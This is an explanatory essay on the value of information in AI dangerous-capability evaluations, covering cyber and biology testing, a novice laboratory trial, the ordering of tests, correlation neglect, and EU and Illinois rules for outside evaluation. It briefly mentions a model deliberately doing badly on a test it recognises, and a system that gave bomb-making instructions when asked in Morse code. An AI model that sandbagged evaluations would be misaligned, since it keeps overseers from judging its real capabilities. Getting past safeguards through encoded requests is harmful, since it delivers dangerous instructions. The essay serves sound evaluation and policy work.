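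OpenAI might have kept some of these measures after a result below the threshold, since a model just below it can still do harm, but it probably would not have kept all of them. The later evaluations pass the test because a plausible result would have removed the reason for at least one expensive restriction.

The next round of cyber tests mattered less to the release decision. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so no result could raise GPT-6.2 Astra's rating above its predecessor's. A clean result was also very unlikely, because the model was newer and generally stronger. ExploitBench, one of the main tests, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for that model, so a later model cannot score higher. OpenAI can still learn from such tests which attacks its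 safeguards need to stop, but it could have predicted the rating without them.

The cyber rating may also have reduced the value of GPT-6.2's biology tests. Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not confident, partly because a model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly on it. He said he would worry more if OpenAI had not already rated the model Critical for cyberattacks. Measures such as tighter security and closer monitoring can reduce both dangers. To the extent that they do, an alarming biology result would leave OpenAI with less to change, though it would still matter for filters that deal only with biology.

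### A laboratory trial that disagreed with the benchmarks

All the biology scores so far come from written or computer-based work, or from experts judging plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helped people with real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic code.

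In the trial by Scale AI and its partners, novices with AI had answered biosecurity benchmark questions about four times as accurately as those without it, which would have suggested a large effect. In the laboratory, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though. The largest of these differences was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

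The trial's result is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of that time and weak evidence against a moderate one. So few people finished that, if the models truly raised the completion rate from about 7% to 13%, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. The trial is also a reason for caution about the team exercises at Anthropic, where most participants believed they could not have done the work without the model. People's sense of how much AI has helped them may not match what they can do with it, especially in a laboratory.

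For later models, the trial may be most useful for interpreting written tests. Suppose the developer in the running example learns from laboratory work that its first evaluation raises an alarm on 40% of safe models, instead of the 10% it had assumed. An alarm then raises the probability of danger from 10% to only 18%, compared with 47% under the earlier assumption. With the three actions used earlier, the developer should now respond to an alarm by releasing the model with safeguards instead of holding it back. A clean result lowers the probability to 3.6%, and the best action is the same. The trial would therefore have shown that the written test adds nothing to this decision on its own.

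A new trial with current models could matter more directly, mainly for how strict the safeguards should be. Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their leading models as able to help novices with known weapons. If novices succeeded in the laboratory, the companies would have firmer grounds for that assumption and perhaps for stricter filters. If a large trial found no benefit, they would have a reason to loosen some of the filters that block legitimate research.

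Such a trial takes too long to inform the release of the model it studies. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, while SecureBio had 18 days between gaining access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. By the time a trial's results arrive, developers are deciding whether to release stronger models. If novices succeed with the older model, they will probably succeed with a more capable one too, but their failure with the older model does not show that the new one is safe.

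## Ordering, combining and stopping evaluations

At a loss ratio of 19, a second independent evaluation in the running example adds an average of 0.223 per model. This average applies to a developer that must order both evaluations in advance. A developer that already has the first result can do better, because the second evaluation adds nothing after one of the two possible first results and more than the average after the other.

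### After the first result

At this loss ratio, only the 83% of models with a clean first result are worth testing again. The second evaluation has an average value of 0.223/0.83 = 0.27 per model retested.

A developer with a much lower loss ratio should do the opposite and run the second evaluation only after a first alarm. Suppose the ratio is 7/3, so the action threshold is 30%. After a clean first result, even an alarm from the second evaluation raises the probability of danger only to 16.5%, and the developer should still release the model. After a first alarm, the probability is 47%, and a clean second result would bring it back below the threshold. Of every 1,000 models, 170 raise a first alarm, and holding them all loses 90 units. With a second evaluation, the developer holds the 73 models with two alarms and loses 9 units. It releases the other 97, of which 16 are dangerous, and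 loses 16 × 7/3 = 37 units. The second evaluation therefore reduces the total loss by about 44 units, or 0.26 for each model tested again.

| Loss ratio | Second evaluation after an alarm (17%) | Second evaluation after a clean result (83%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7/3 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 49 | 0 | 0.64 |

The developer should run the second evaluation if its value, given the first result, outweighs the expense and delay. Otherwise, the developer should stop evaluating and take the best available action.

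Suppose holding back a safe model costs $100 million, the second evaluation costs $5 million, and each week of delay costs $4 million. At a loss ratio of 19, the second evaluation is worth about $27 million, before costs, after a clean first result. The developer still releases the model 88% of the time after the second evaluation, so each week of testing adds an average delay cost of about $3.5 million. The developer should run the evaluation if it takes less than about six weeks.

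The value of a second evaluation also depends on how the developer arrived at its current probability of danger. *A Note on Complementary and Choice of Information* (Chopra, 2025) compares two people who think they are equally likely to have a disease, one because of a screening result and the other because of family history. If a further test rarely errs when the screening does, the first person should value it more than the second person does. If the two tests tend to err together, the first person should value it less. For example, if the error correlation is 0.5, a developer that reaches a 2.4% probability of danger through a clean first evaluation should value a second at 0.13. A developer that started at 2.4% without testing should value the same evaluation at 0.27.

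A developer can also stop evaluating and add safeguards instead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 did not show that the model had reached the relevant thresholds, but the company could not rule out that further testing would show this. It released the model with stronger protections. This approach makes sense when the protections are less of a burden than running another evaluation and waiting for the results.

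### Waiting for the first result or starting both

Running evaluations one after the other saves money, because the developer can often skip the second, but it takes longer. Chopra describes an investor who can buy a financial report now or wait for a central bank announcement. If the investor waits, the report may be unnecessary, but some opportunities will have passed. A developer faces the same choice when deciding whether to book an outside team before its own results are in.

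The table uses the costs above and assumes that the second evaluation takes three weeks. If both start together, it causes no extra delay.

| Loss ratio | What the second evaluation gains | Cost if both start together | Cost if the second waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/3 | $4.4 million | $5 million | $2.0 million |
| 19 | $22.3 million | $5 million | $12.9 million |

At a loss ratio of 19, the developer will need the second evaluation most of the time, so it should start both at once. At a ratio of 7/3, it will need the second only after the first raises an alarm. Starting both at once would then cost more than the developer gains from the second evaluation, but keeping the second in reserve is still worthwhile.

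### Which evaluation to run first

When two evaluations differ in cost, the usual advice is to run the cheaper one first. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of the EU's AI Office, recommends starting with simple tests that a dangerous model would be very unlikely to fail, then moving to more demanding methods if the model passes or the results are inconclusive.

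Their example concerns finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. HonestCyberEval points the model to the code that contains the flaw, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more vulnerabilities and appears to be the most expensive of the three. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval and ask for the others only if it sees signs of higher risk.

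Suppose a cheap screening test raises an alarm on 99% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones, with errors independent of the main evaluation's. At a loss ratio of 19, the developer can release the 451 models in every 1,000 that get a clean result, since only one of them is dangerous, and run the main evaluation on the other 549. The total loss is 0.44 per model, slightly less than the 0.47 from running the main evaluation on every model. Reversing the order would give the same final decisions but require the main evaluation every time. The screening test should come first if it costs less than about 54% as much as the main evaluation.

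A screening test is useful only while some models still get clean results. If every new model triggers it, the test delays the main evaluation without ever replacing it.

Some clean results also need further investigation. Following up only on alarms suits the screening test, because a clean result there lowers the probability of danger to 0.2%. The main evaluation misses one dangerous model in five, so at a loss ratio of 19 only its clean results need checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework built around "early warning evaluations," with alert thresholds meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical capability level. The review gives the framework a low mark for evaluation frequency because it doesn't explain how large its safety buffer is or what determines how often the tests run. The buffer matters a great deal if a clean result on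 the early warning test ends the inquiry, because nobody will then examine the dangerous models that the test missed.

### Looking more than one step ahead

The stopping rule can fail if the developer applies it to one evaluation at a time. At a loss ratio of 49, the two evaluations are valuable only together, so such a developer would run neither.

When a quantity has diminishing returns, choosing the best addition at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. This guarantee does not apply to value of information in general. Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that value of information need not have diminishing returns, even when the observations are conditionally independent. The observations in the running example are conditionally independent, yet choosing one step at a time achieves none of the possible value.

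*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires more than 50% confidence, neither flag is enough on its own. The second source needs to examine only the patients flagged by the first, about 11 in every 1,000.

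The remedy is to value whole plans of evaluations rather than each evaluation separately. At a loss ratio of 49, the plan is to run one evaluation, stop if it raises an alarm, and otherwise run the second. This takes 1.83 evaluations on average and is worthwhile if each costs less than 0.29. At a loss ratio of 300, release requires three clean results. A developer with two clean results might conclude that testing has changed nothing and stop, although a third evaluation would be worth 0.57. The developer should stop only when no plan starting from its current position is worth the cost.

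### Fixed rules for combining results

A developer may prefer a simple rule, such as holding the model if any evaluation raises an alarm. If the loss ratio doesn't suit the rule, adding a second evaluation can be harmful. The table gives the average loss per model.

| Loss ratio | No evaluation | First evaluation only | Hold on any alarm | Hold only on two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/3 | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.180 | 0.093 |
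| 19 | 0.900 | 0.470 | 0.247 | 0.693 |

At a loss ratio of 7/3, holding a model on any alarm keeps back 171 safe models in every 1,000 and releases 4 dangerous ones, for a loss of 171 + 4 × 7/3 = 180 units. The first evaluation alone loses 90 + 20 × 7/3 = 137. Adding the second therefore raises the loss by 0.044 units per model, even before counting the price of the evaluation. Holding only on two alarms would instead lower the loss by the same 0.044, because the error rates happen to match. At a loss ratio of 19, holding on any alarm is the better rule, and holding only on two alarms raises the loss by 0.223 units per model.

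If a developer holds a release after any alarm, each added evaluation also makes that rule stricter. If each evaluation raises a false alarm on 10% of safe models, and the errors are independent, the developer would hold back 41% of safe models with five evaluations and 65% with ten. It can avoid tightening the rule unintentionally by deciding in advance what to do after each combination of results.

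### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a sensible rule can fail if the developer misjudges how correlated the evaluations' errors are. Suppose the loss ratio is 49, which puts the release threshold at a 2% probability of danger, and the error correlation is 0.9. A developer that treats the evaluations as independent will believe that two clean results lower the probability of danger to 0.55%, and it will release the model. The true probability is 2.2%, which is above the threshold.

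In every 1,000 models, 802 safe and 18.4 dangerous ones get two clean results. Holding them would lose 802 units, while releasing them loses 18.4 × 49 ≈ 902. Releasing them therefore leaves the developer 0.10 units per model worse off than holding every model without any evaluation, although it had expected to be 0.533 better off.

Combining information from related sources as though they were independent is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues cite several experiments in which people made this mistake, as well as work with radiologists whose diagnoses sometimes got worse when they received AI predictions. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) derives the mistake from a failure to think through hypothetical cases. People have to consider such a case when they are asked how likely the second evaluation would be to miss a dangerous model that the first had missed.

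Amin and colleagues model a person who receives advice from an AI system, but the same mathematics applies to two evaluations. They show that the benefit of a second source equals its value when used correctly minus a penalty for misuse. For numerical estimates, they measure overlap as the share of the second source's information that the first already contains. If the overlap is below one half, the second source helps even someone who ignores the overlap. If it is above one half, a weak second source makes that person's estimate worse.

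For instance, suppose the first source reduces the expected squared error from 1 to 0.5. The second is half as precise, and three-quarters of its information overlaps with the first's. By their formulas, adding the second source would reduce the error to 0.49 for someone who allowed for the overlap, but increase it to 0.52 for someone who ignored the overlap.

Ignoring the correlation between the two evaluations' errors does not always lead to a bad release decision. At a loss ratio of 19, the best action after each pair of results is the same whether the correlation is 0 or 0.9. A developer that ignored the correlation would still act correctly, but it would value the second evaluation at 0.223 when it was worth 0.022.

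A developer that understands the correlation could also take advantage of readers who don't. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a theoretical result by Levy and colleagues, in which a sender can lead an audience with correlation neglect to almost any belief by sending many suitably correlated signals. In the running example, the probability of danger is 2.4% after five copies of one clean evaluation, but a reader who took them for five independent evaluations would put it at about 1 in 17,000. Amin and colleagues suggest presenting new information separately from redundant information. An outside evaluator could do this by reporting its own test results separately from conclusions that rely on the developer's data.

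### Reasons beyond the present release

An evaluation that cannot change whether a developer releases a model may still help it choose safeguards. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the company's first model to trigger an early warning for chemical and biological risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this led to additional protections. An analyst should include the choice of safeguards in the list of actions before applying the adds-nothing test. Otherwise, the test will rule out evaluations that are useful for designing safeguards.

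Evaluations can also improve later decisions. Suppose a developer with a loss ratio of 49 thinks its two evaluations are equally likely to have an error correlation of 0 or 0.9. On average it gains by releasing after two clean results, but it loses 0.10 per model if the correlation is 0.9. A study that determined the correlation would save it an average of 0.05 per release, or $5 million if holding back a safe model costs $100 million. Over ten similar later releases, the study would save $50 million, even if it finished too late for the current one. The saving would be smaller if new models or test methods soon made the study out of date.

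The third reason is that other people also have decisions to make. A company with a loss ratio of 7/3 gains nothing from a second evaluation after a clean first result, because it will release the model anyway. A regulator with a loss ratio of 49 would not accept one clean result but would accept two, so the second evaluation is worth 0.64 to the regulator, in the regulator's own units.

Government evaluators may bring knowledge that companies lack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that state-backed teams have special expertise in national security risks. Charnock and colleagues add that outside testing can help governments anticipate emerging risks and makes it harder for developers to publish only their most favorable results. Evaluations can have these benefits even if the developer doesn't change its mind, as long as the evaluator shares its findings with someone who can act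 on them.

The company pays for such an evaluation while others receive much of the benefit, so the company will tend to run too few. This is an argument for requiring some outside evaluation by law.

### What the law requires

The EU and Illinois have both created duties that involve outsiders, but only the EU's concern testing the model itself.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code from the European Commission. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

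The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model before it goes on the EU market. There are two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. A company can also skip outside testing if it searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

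The think tank interface had argued for a narrower rule that allowed an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. That rule would have required outside tests even for minor updates that were unlikely to change a release decision. The Code's exception for similar models avoids some of those tests, but it relies on the earlier model having been evaluated correctly.

Evaluators must receive adequate access, information and time, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 took ten business days. Charnock and colleagues suggest that access should depend partly on the stakes. Basic access might be enough for a minor update, but evaluators might need access to the model's internals when the release decision depends on their results.

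The Code also requires signatories to tell the EU's AI Office whether and how outside evaluators informed the decision to proceed. Signatories must describe foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A full answer would show which findings could have changed the decision, information that many published system cards omit.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

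The details below come from the engrossed text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Signatories with the most advanced models | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million |
| What the outsider does | Tests the model for systemic risks | Audits compliance with the act and with the developer's own safety framework |
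| When | Before the model goes on the EU market | Every year from 2028 |
| What the developer reports | Available evaluator reports, sent to the AI Office | A summary and a redacted audit report, published within 30 days |

The Illinois act does not require auditors to test a model. The developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose at release how much they were involved, but it does not have to hire an outside evaluator for each release. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. These rules make the auditor independent, but an auditor checking records may still rely on the developer's own flawed tests.

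Neither set of rules allows a developer to skip a required outside evaluation just because no result would change the release decision. A signatory to the Code can still use value of information to choose among outside evaluations, and should prefer one that does not share the errors of the signatory's own tests.

### An excuse to test less?

A company in a hurry could use this arithmetic to justify cancelling inconvenient tests. With an action threshold of 5%, the evaluation in the running example has no value for priors below 0.65%, so a developer could justify releasing the model untested just by claiming a prior of 0.5%.

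Skipping the evaluation because the prior is 0.5% would require high confidence in that prior. If the true prior were 10%, releasing every model untested would lose 1.9 per model, versus 0.47 with the evaluation. If the evaluation costs 0.05, a 6% chance that the true prior is 10% rather than 0.5% is enough to justify running it. Reviewers should therefore challenge the prior before arguing about the value calculated from it.

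Anyone deciding whether to skip an evaluation should also ask which action the developer would take without it. At a loss ratio of 300, a second evaluation adds nothing because the developer will hold the model anyway, so skipping it puts nobody in danger. An evaluation also adds nothing if the developer will release the model whatever the result, but then the developer should have to show its prior, loss ratio and estimated error rates to someone with no stake in the release.

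The calculation covers only results that somebody thought to list. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this flaw only after the system's release. The paper concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability. A table of alarms and clean results would leave out the value of revealing a danger that nobody had considered. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring open-ended testing, and a developer could likewise set aside a fixed amount of time for it without having to show that each test might affect a decision.

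The same reasoning often justifies more testing. At a loss ratio of 49 it justifies two evaluations where a one-at-a-time rule would justify none, and at 300 it justifies three. Mougan and colleagues also argue that the precautionary principle in EU law gives considerable weight to continuing to test until evaluators are adequately confident in their risk estimate. They weigh an evaluation's burden against the information it provides about the risk, whether or not that information would change a decision. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for weighing the two.

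A developer could make its stopping rule harder to misuse by writing it into its published safety framework, along with the loss ratio and the results that would end testing. From 2028, Illinois auditors could check whether the developer had followed the rule. A developer that had chosen a very low loss ratio could still pass, because the audit would check only compliance.
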